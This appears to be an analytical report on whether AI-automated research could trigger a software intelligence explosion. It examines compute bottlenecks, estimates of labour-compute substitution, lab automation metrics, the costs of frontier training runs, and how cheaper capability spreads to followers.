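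Suppose each round of improvement takes four months, and the gains grow from 2× in the first round to 4× in the second, 8× in the third, and so on. Capability is then 64 times higher after one year and about two million times higher after two. This growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. Now suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 months, so even a fixed gain per round would make capability infinite by then.

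Training time makes very short rounds difficult. The $694 million run in the earlier examples takes 145 days on 100,000 chips. Forethought points out that better algorithms can shorten both training runs and experiments, so the rounds could get faster as research advanced. But if a developer used a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency entirely to shorten the run, training would take 48 days and produce a model no more capable than before. To get a better model as well, it would need a run longer than 48 days or more chips.

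Some improvements don't require a new training run. Faster kernels let a developer run more copies of its existing agents immediately, and a better program for controlling those agents can make them more effective within days. These changes can shorten a round, but nobody has measured how much a fixed model could gain from better control programs.

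## Whether scarce experiment compute stops the loop

AI agents can do the work of many extra researchers, but they can't increase the number of chips a laboratory has for experiments. If every promising idea needs a test on a large training run, extra researchers mostly lengthen the wait for chips. Progress would then depend on experiment compute, the compute used for trial runs rather than released models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't include this limit in its model. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the shortages that could weaken the algorithm loop, but their calibration doesn't estimate its effect. The one attempt to measure it produced two opposite results. The figures that laboratories publish about automation mostly measure how much work agents do, not how much cheaper capability has become.

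### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Economists often describe the trade-off with this formula:

**F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

Here F is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (people and AI agents) and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and when σ is zero, only the scarcer input counts.

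The table shows research effort when labour grows and the number of chips stays the same, with equal weights on the two inputs.

| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2× | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.0 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

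With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles research effort. With σ at 0.83, the inputs are still complements, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so ten years of progress would take four months. A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent endless acceleration and still allow a very large fall in the cost of a given capability.

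Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze how σ affects a loop with fixed hardware once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, acceleration needs only a return to research above 1, as in Forethought's analysis of full automation. If σ equals 1 and the inputs have equal weight, the return must be above 2. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and progress explodes only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because under it a constant staff of human researchers would also have produced an explosion.

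### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A laboratory that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee. Their model turns this into an equation:

**ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant**

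The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, was 2.58, based on 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. This means that when the average wage doubled relative to the price of a unit of compute, compute per employee rose about sixfold. On this measure, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

The calculation counts a FLOP in 2024 as equally useful for research as a FLOP in 2014. But if researchers need to test ideas near the scale of the best current models, each test takes more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used for training. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from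 zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of experiments rose. If the price of a FLOP halves while frontier training runs become eight times larger, an experiment at a hundredth of frontier scale costs four times as much. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout the period. That suggests substitution if compute is measured in FLOP, because they were buying more of something that had become cheaper. If it is measured in experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

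Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Once the calculation controls for training compute, only the number of staff is left to explain. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The headcounts also mix researchers with product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

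The estimate based on compute is fragile too. In one robustness check, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered it from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which is below 1 and implies complements. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless call the results qualitatively similar. The change would make little practical difference, because at 0.89, with equal weights, the ceiling on research effort would be more than 300 times its current level. An estimate near zero would lower that ceiling much further, and the estimate based on experiments stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

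### Testing the trade-off directly

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. They argue that existing answers rest on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ.

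The table shows why historical data are a poor guide to σ. If labour doubles, research effort rises 1.3-fold with σ at 0.5 and 1.5-fold with σ at 2. Research progress is so hard to measure that a researcher could hardly tell these apart. The gap becomes large only when the ratio of labour to compute changes a great deal, so a trial would have to change it that much.

A laboratory could create such a change cheaply by randomly choosing some teams to work with a tenth of their usual chips. By the same formula, their output would fall to 18% of normal if σ is 0.5, but only to 43% if σ is 2. However, these teams could borrow ideas that better-equipped colleagues had already tested, which would make them look less dependent on compute than they are. A trial lasting a few weeks would also miss discoveries that take years.

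### Ways to need less compute

Laboratories could try to get around a shortage of chips by running smaller experiments, choosing experiments better or making each one more efficient. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum version of the Forethought article, also argued from history that the shortage can't be severe, because the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either input halting progress. Tom Davidson, who wrote the article, found this persuasive against the simple formula and concluded that σ, if below 1, should be above 0.83. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

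If tests at a thousandth of frontier compute reliably predict results at the frontier, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments as they could at full scale. Muon, for example, carried over from the speedrun to models thousands of times larger. But a fixed ratio between test size and frontier size gives only a one-time increase in the number of experiments, which, as Whitfill and Wu note, doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change those conditions, agents would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

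Scarce compute is harder to work around when progress depends on scale. Members of the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature and ran some small tests for *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI. They found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from small versions.

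However, a method whose benefit grows with scale can still look promising on small models. Gundlach and colleagues could already see the Transformer's growing advantage on models with fewer than 30 million weights, but they knew what to look for and used a mature design, while the people developing the first Transformers had neither advantage. Small gains are harder to measure. Estimates of Muon's speed-up still range from 1.1× to 1.4×, even after comparisons on far larger models. Small runs may therefore be good enough to find another advance as large as the Transformer but poor at telling a 1% improvement from none, and most of the improvements that agents currently find are small.

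The price of near-frontier experiments has also risen mainly because frontier runs kept growing. With a fixed number of chips, runs would stop growing, so a laboratory could keep running the same number of these experiments, and it could run more by moving chips from training to research. The historical experiments estimate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with fixed hardware, although a constant number of experiments would still be a bottleneck if σ were close to zero.

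Agents could make better use of the chips by choosing experiments more carefully. Agents in the ComputeWise study wasted about half of their GPU time, so eliminating the waste would almost double what they could do. That gain, too, is available only once. Further improvement would take better judgement about which ideas to test, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains one of the few attempts to measure that judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's answer beat the researcher's 51% of the time, and the later Claude Mythos Preview's did so 64% of the time.

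The test favours the models, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the comparison with people.

More efficient code lets the same chips run more experiments, but only until utilisation reaches its limit. Gains from better algorithms have no known limit, and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency cuts the compute needed to repeat an old experiment by two-thirds. But if the laboratory also makes its frontier model more capable, this doesn't relieve the shortage, because experiments that keep up with that model need as large a share of the chips as before.

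In another project, in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed all the experiments. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and finding a version that does would require larger experiments.

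### Signs of a shortage inside laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute "another gating factor for progress" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, which could mean that agents help researchers get more from each chip. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total compute also grew, roughly quadrupling in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. The record would be evidence that researchers are getting more from each chip only if experiments had grown faster than research compute, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check.

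On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if chips were scarcer than ideas. OpenAI's data don't show how valuable those experiments were.

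Anthropic describes a similar surplus, with its staff now producing far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. But it names human code review as a new bottleneck, so compute is not the only scarce resource.

Agents also use chips that could run experiments. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used by coding agents is hard to interpret without the starting share. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would barely affect experiments, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would take away about half their chips. A laboratory that runs a million AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips has to choose between using more chips for the researchers' reasoning and using more for their experiments.

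### What laboratories measure

Laboratories have published several measures of how much research they have automated. All the figures in the table come from the companies themselves.

| Company | Measure | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3× in May 2025, 52× in April 2026 | Internal test |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8× from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Internal records |
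| Anthropic | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | 4× (median answer) | Survey of 130 research staff |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Ratings of work records |
| OpenAI | Median use of its Codex agent in research | 56× from November 2025 to June 2026 | Text that the agents generated |
| OpenAI | Agent working time per human workday | 3.1 eight-hour days in August 2026 | Usage records |

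The 52-fold speed-up comes from a test in which Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The test is useful for comparing models, and it shows that newer ones are much better at well-defined optimisation, but it does not directly measure how much cheaper training has become. Anthropic warns that the number depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". In METR's speedrun study, which started from heavily optimised code, the best agent gained only 1.5%.

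Measures of code output are less directly related to cost. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Even useful code may leave training costs unchanged. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Such fixes improve the service, but perhaps nobody would have paid a person to make them.

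The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which applies a scale developed by Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale as running from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, but none had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records.

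A share of tasks is weak evidence of speed. If the 26% were a share of working hours and Claude reduced those hours to zero, the remaining 74% would limit the speedup to 1.35× by Amdahl's law. Help with the other tasks would raise the speedup and waiting for experiments would lower it, but an index of who does the work measures neither effect.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same report shows that people still do a good deal of steering. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

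OpenAI's usage figures measure an input to research. By mid-August, the median researcher was using agents that would cost more than $600 a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the source of the 56-fold increase, doesn't show how much more research resulted. The company also has a commercial interest in the numbers because it sells the agent whose success it is measuring, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out.

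### Surveys and trials of productivity

Staff surveys are at least about output, but people are poor at estimating how fast they would have worked without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold median. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in METR's survey have the same weakness.

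Randomised trials can measure how AI affects developers' speed, rather than relying on guesses. In early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on some randomly chosen tasks and not on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). A larger trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

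METR (2026) considers the newer results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the people who expected the most from it tended to stay away. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

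These problems probably make the estimated gain too small, and METR thinks developers were getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before. But the trial can't show how much more. It also covered open-source software work that didn't involve waiting for training runs, so it couldn't reveal a compute bottleneck. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts the fourfold figure from Anthropic's researchers.

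### Whether progress has sped up

If automation has already made research much more productive, capability should be rising faster than before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found the evidence inconclusive after Mythos Preview was released. Mythos might represent an acceleration, especially on agentic tasks, but it was a single data point. Its performance could also be explained by an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat.

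The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 (GPT-5) in August 2025 to 174 by November 2026, or about 19 points a year. The earlier rate in the benchmark paper by Ho and colleagues was about 13. If growth in training compute contributed as much as before and better algorithms caused the entire difference, algorithms would be adding 13 points a year instead of 7. Under Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, algorithmic efficiency would then be growing about sevenfold a year instead of threefold. That would be a large change in the cost of a fixed capability, but the calculation is based on two record scores, and faster growth in compute could explain some or all of the extra points.

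Anthropic's report doesn't break down recent gains either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*, so it can't show how much came from AI's own contribution and how much from more compute, more data and human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the company had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself.

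Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish more informative measures: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Growth in algorithmic efficiency would show directly whether a given capability was getting cheaper to train. The spending shares would help show whether laboratories were replacing experiments with AI labour or having to buy more of both.

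## What a frontier developer has to pay for

The $694 million in the earlier examples is the rental value of one final training run, which produces a released model's weights. Final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and the company also had to pay staff and run its models for users. Halving the cost of final runs therefore lowers a developer's total spending by only a few per cent. Making all of a developer's compute more productive saves far more, but research agents add costs of their own.

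### Rental value, amortised cost and up-front price

The run takes 347 million chip-hours, so a developer needs about 145,000 chips to finish it in 100 days. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and the network, the cluster costs $5.8 billion, more than eight times the rental value of the run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that the rest of the server adds about 64% to the price of a chip, and that networking adds another 23% to the price of the server, so a $40,000 total implies a chip price of just under $20,000. If the chip alone cost $25,000, the cluster would cost $7.3 billion.

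| Measure | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Even depreciation over six years | 100 days of the hardware's life | $264 million |
| Amortised cost, by the 2024 study's method | Value lost in 100 days as better chips appear | $511 million |
| Rental value at $2 per chip-hour | Hardware, building, power, operation and the owner's profit | $694 million |
| Up-front price of the hardware | Chips, servers and network | $5.8 billion |
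| Up-front price with data centre | The same, plus the building and its equipment | About $8.9 billion |

The up-front price is so much higher because the run uses only a small part of the cluster's working life. Google's servers generally have a useful life of six years, and 100 days is 4.6% of that. The two depreciation figures differ by almost half because the 2024 study assumes that hardware loses value fastest when it is new. Rent is higher than either depreciation figure because it also has to cover the owner's other costs, including those of chips that nobody is renting.

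The study estimated that GPT-4's training hardware cost $800 million to buy, while the final run's share of that cost, plus energy, was only $40 million. The ratio between the two depends on how long the run lasts and how old the hardware is when it starts. If the developer in the example could wait 200 days for the run to finish, it would need half as many chips and the cluster would cost $2.9 billion, but the rental value of the run would stay the same.

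The last row of the table is the least certain. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking, and 35% into data centres. Applying that split to the example adds $3.1 billion. But some of Google's new buildings may be for chips it has not yet installed, and Google designs its own chips, which cost it less than Nvidia's would.

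OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. Cloud companies pay the up-front price and recover it through rent.

### Experiments and failed runs

Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at several scales, generates training data and trains models it never releases. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final runs at 9.6% of the $5 billion and made the same calculation for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending.

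| Developer or model | R&D compute | Share used by final runs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Estimated spending |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Filing and estimated run costs |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Filing and estimated run costs |
| Olmo 3 | 8.3 million GPU-hours | 17.8% | Measured use |
| Moshi | About 3.4 million GPU-hours | Under 4% | Measured use |

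The company figures rest on several guesses. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. It also doubled a reported $1 billion charge for research compute because it assumed OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years. Without the doubling, the final runs would be about 12% of the total. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% if the final runs of one family of video models are excluded, although Denain and Wu could not also exclude the research behind those models.

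All three company figures measure spending. Chips tend to be less busy during experiments than during final runs, because researchers wait between jobs, fix bugs and restart failed work. The final run therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

The last two rows avoid these guesses because the developers recorded their own compute use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, or about 82% of the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final runs would cost $3 million and the whole project $16.7 million. In an earlier project centred on pretraining, development took only about half of the compute.

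Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, where the final run is large compared with the tests before it. It took more than 91% of the compute for each post-training stage and 97.5% for the stage that adjusts the data mixture late in pretraining.

Some of this compute goes to runs that fail. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that failed experiments used 10% of the compute for Moshi, a speech model. The developers discarded 42% of all runs because of bugs, wrong configurations or poor settings, but they usually stopped these runs early. Short runs to find bugs used another 3.9%, about as much as training the final model. The final run's share of compute is probably lower for Moshi than for a typical language model, since speech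 researchers have fewer scaling laws for testing ideas on small models. Developers also lose time during final runs. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the last reinforcement learning stage for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about five days, and stability problems wasted at least one of them.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of people mistaking the cost of a training run for the cost of a model. DeepSeek's technical report from December 2024 lists 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At the report's price of $2 an hour, the total is $5.576 million, which the report says excludes earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as at MiniMax or OpenAI, all the R&D compute would cost between $25 million and $58 million, not counting staff and purchased data. Buying the 2,048-chip cluster used for the run would cost $82 million at the $40,000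 per chip assumed above.

### Staff, data and electricity

The 2024 study also estimated what four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, cost to develop. Staff pay, including equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. The study assumed that all of development took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, but the three companies in the table above spent 4.4 to 10 times as much on R&D compute as on their final runs. If the ratio was that high for the four older models, staff accounted for a smaller share of the cost than the study estimated.

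The estimate leaves out the cost of getting data. Developers buy text, expert answers and practice tasks from outside companies, and they also make data with their own models, which takes chips. The Olmo 3 team used 4.9 million processor-hours on a separate supercomputer to make data. The table doesn't include these hours because the processors are much weaker than H100s.

Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. An H100 under heavy load draws about 600 watts, and Morrison and colleagues roughly double that to allow for the rest of the server, cooling and other losses. At that rate, the run in the example would use about 435 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $35 million, or 5% of the rental value. But the cluster also needs a site that can supply about 180 megawatts. A developer that can't find one has to wait or split the run between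 sites.

### Spending on training and on users

The 2024 study found that the amortised cost of the largest final training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2023 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), and projected a run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Over much of the same period, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about threefold a year, by the most cited estimate. Developers were increasing their spending as well as improving their algorithms, so frontier models became more expensive even as it became cheaper to match earlier ones. Run size has not grown steadily since then. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception to the company's pattern of using about 100 times more compute for each numbered generation.

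Total spending on compute kept rising. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about ten times what the example cluster needs.

A growing share of this compute goes to serving users. By the estimates above, R&D took almost three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but about half of its compute in 2025. If the 2025 split held in 2026 and final runs still took a tenth of R&D spending, OpenAI would spend about $2.5 billion of its $50 billion on final runs. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, but even twice that amount would be a small part of the total.

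Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. That sum covers both training models and running them for customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, or about 45 years of spending at the rate of the first half of 2026.

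Capital expenditure by the cloud companies is larger still. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald calculates that their plans for the full year total $720 billion to $740 billion. These totals are a poor measure of the price of a frontier system, because they include Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and chips that the companies rent to others. They also leave out some building costs. Meta, for example, is paying a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and will lease them from 2028 and 2029.

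The spending has begun to strain even these companies. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

### How much each improvement saves

This report uses a hypothetical annual bill to compare the savings. The bill includes the example training run, rounded to $0.7 billion. As at OpenAI, final training runs take a tenth of R&D compute, and serving users costs as much as all R&D compute. Staff cost $3 billion, near the lower end of the 2024 study's range. The amounts for research agents and purchased data are guesses. The developer rents its chips, so the compute costs already include buildings and power.

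| Item | Cost, $ billion | Faster kernels | Better training-run design | More automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 0.7 | Lower | Lower | No direct effect |
| Experiments, failed runs and data generation | 5.8 | Lower | Lower if tests can shrink too | Higher if agents run more tests |
| Running research agents | 0.5 | Lower | Depends on the model | Higher |
| Serving users | 7.0 | Lower | Depends on the model | No direct effect |
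| Staff | 3.0 | No effect | No effect | Uncertain |
| Purchased data | 0.5 | No effect | Lower if less data is enough | Uncertain |
| Total | 17.5 | | | |

Faster kernels can reduce every compute cost, but each kernel helps only with the work that uses it. A faster backward pass saves nothing when the developer serves users, because a finished model doesn't update its weights. Kernels for running models help more widely, because reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate long answers before it can be trained on them. Generating these answers took 87% of the energy in the last training stages of Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. Generation took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and left the chips assigned to training idle about three-quarters of the time. An agent that speeds up text generation can therefore lower the cost of post-training, research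 agents and serving users.

A better training-run design always lowers the cost of the final run for a given capability, but its effect on serving costs depends on the size of the resulting model. Developers expect large savings on serving in any case. Meta, for example, found its Muse models very compute-intensive to run and expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

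The next table shows how several changes would affect the developer's bill, assuming the same work as before except where noted.

| Change | New bill, $ billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Final run costs half as much | 17.2 | −2% |
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 50% on all compute | 14.7 | −16% |
| All R&D compute becomes twice as productive | 14.0 | −20% |
| All compute becomes twice as productive | 10.5 | −40% |
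| The same, with four times as much work by agents | 11.3 | −36% |
| The same, with four times as many experiments as well | 20.0 | +14% |

Halving the cost of the final run saves only $0.35 billion. Even if final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute, as at MiniMax, the saving would be only 4.5% of the total. Doubling the productivity of all compute saves $7 billion, which is less than half of the total because the cost of staff and purchased data doesn't fall.

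The last two rows show how automated research can use up the savings. In most runs of METR's speedrun study, agents spent between $2 and $9 on experiments for every dollar spent on their own work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a similar ratio for a leading company with heavily automated research, which would use 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

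Running the agents may no longer be a small expense either. Based on customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents costs more than $600 a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The 2024 study assumed that a typical member of an AI development team cost $330,000 a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than customers would for the same use. Agents lower the total bill only if their discoveries, or the staff time they replace, are worth more than the compute they use.

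The same proportions determine how much capital the developer needs. At $2 per chip-hour, the $14 billion of compute in the invented bill pays for about 800,000 chips running all year. That hardware would cost $32 billion up front, excluding buildings. Halving the cost of the final run would free 2.5% of the chip-hours, or $0.8 billion of hardware, while making all compute twice as productive would free $16 billion of hardware. The developer would still need enough connected chips to finish its largest run on time, but in this example that run needs fewer than a fifth of the chips.

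These savings apply to chips that nobody has bought yet. A developer can't return a cluster when an agent finds a better kernel, and a company with long-term contracts owes the same rent even if it no longer needs all the chips. For such a developer, an efficiency gain first creates spare computing capacity. It reduces spending only if the developer, or another company that rents the spare chips, then orders fewer new ones.

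## Who gains when capability becomes cheaper

Efficiency gains that cut a large developer's costs also let smaller developers train models they couldn't afford before. The leaders can use the same gains to build better models. In 2026, the best downloadable models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, but a developer that wanted to join the leaders needed a budget that grew as fast as theirs.

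### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance p that an investment of i dollars buys as

**p = f_a(f_h(i))**

The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Because chips and algorithms both improve, a given level of performance costs less each year (called the access effect), and a given sum buys a better model each year (called the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better one.

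Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. The large investor reaches a new capability first. The company reaches it later and the individual later still, but by then the large investor has moved further ahead. Dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws to exploit, would spread in the same order.

The basic argument assumes that every developer's budget stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from new methods, and that they use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three, and none of these assumptions describes 2025 and 2026 well.

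The table shows how much the first assumption matters. It starts with a training run that costs $500 million. The middle columns show what a follower would later pay to match that model if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 or 10 each year and chip prices stay the same. The last column shows what a frontier run would cost if leaders' spending per run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, as it did on average from 2016 to 2023.

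| Years later | Matching the original model, 3× a year | Matching the original model, 10× a year | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $167 million | $50 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2 | $56 million | $5 million | $2.9 billion |
| 3 | $19 million | $0.5 million | $6.9 billion |

After three years, a developer with $19 million could match the original model even at the slower rate, but a frontier run would cost about 370 times as much. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether states can build their own advanced AI, also cites a faster growth rate of 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would bring the frontier run to $21 billion after three years. All these figures exclude staff and experiments, although a follower can save on experiments by copying methods that others have tested.

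*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario with a similar split, in which the cost of a frontier run rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or to $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. The cost of matching the previous frontier falls from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions, because followers start from free models and distil better ones.

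### How far behind the followers are

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI estimated that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that day's best open model, so an open model could count as having caught up while still scoring slightly lower.

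Requiring a higher score lengthens open models' lag behind the frontier to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

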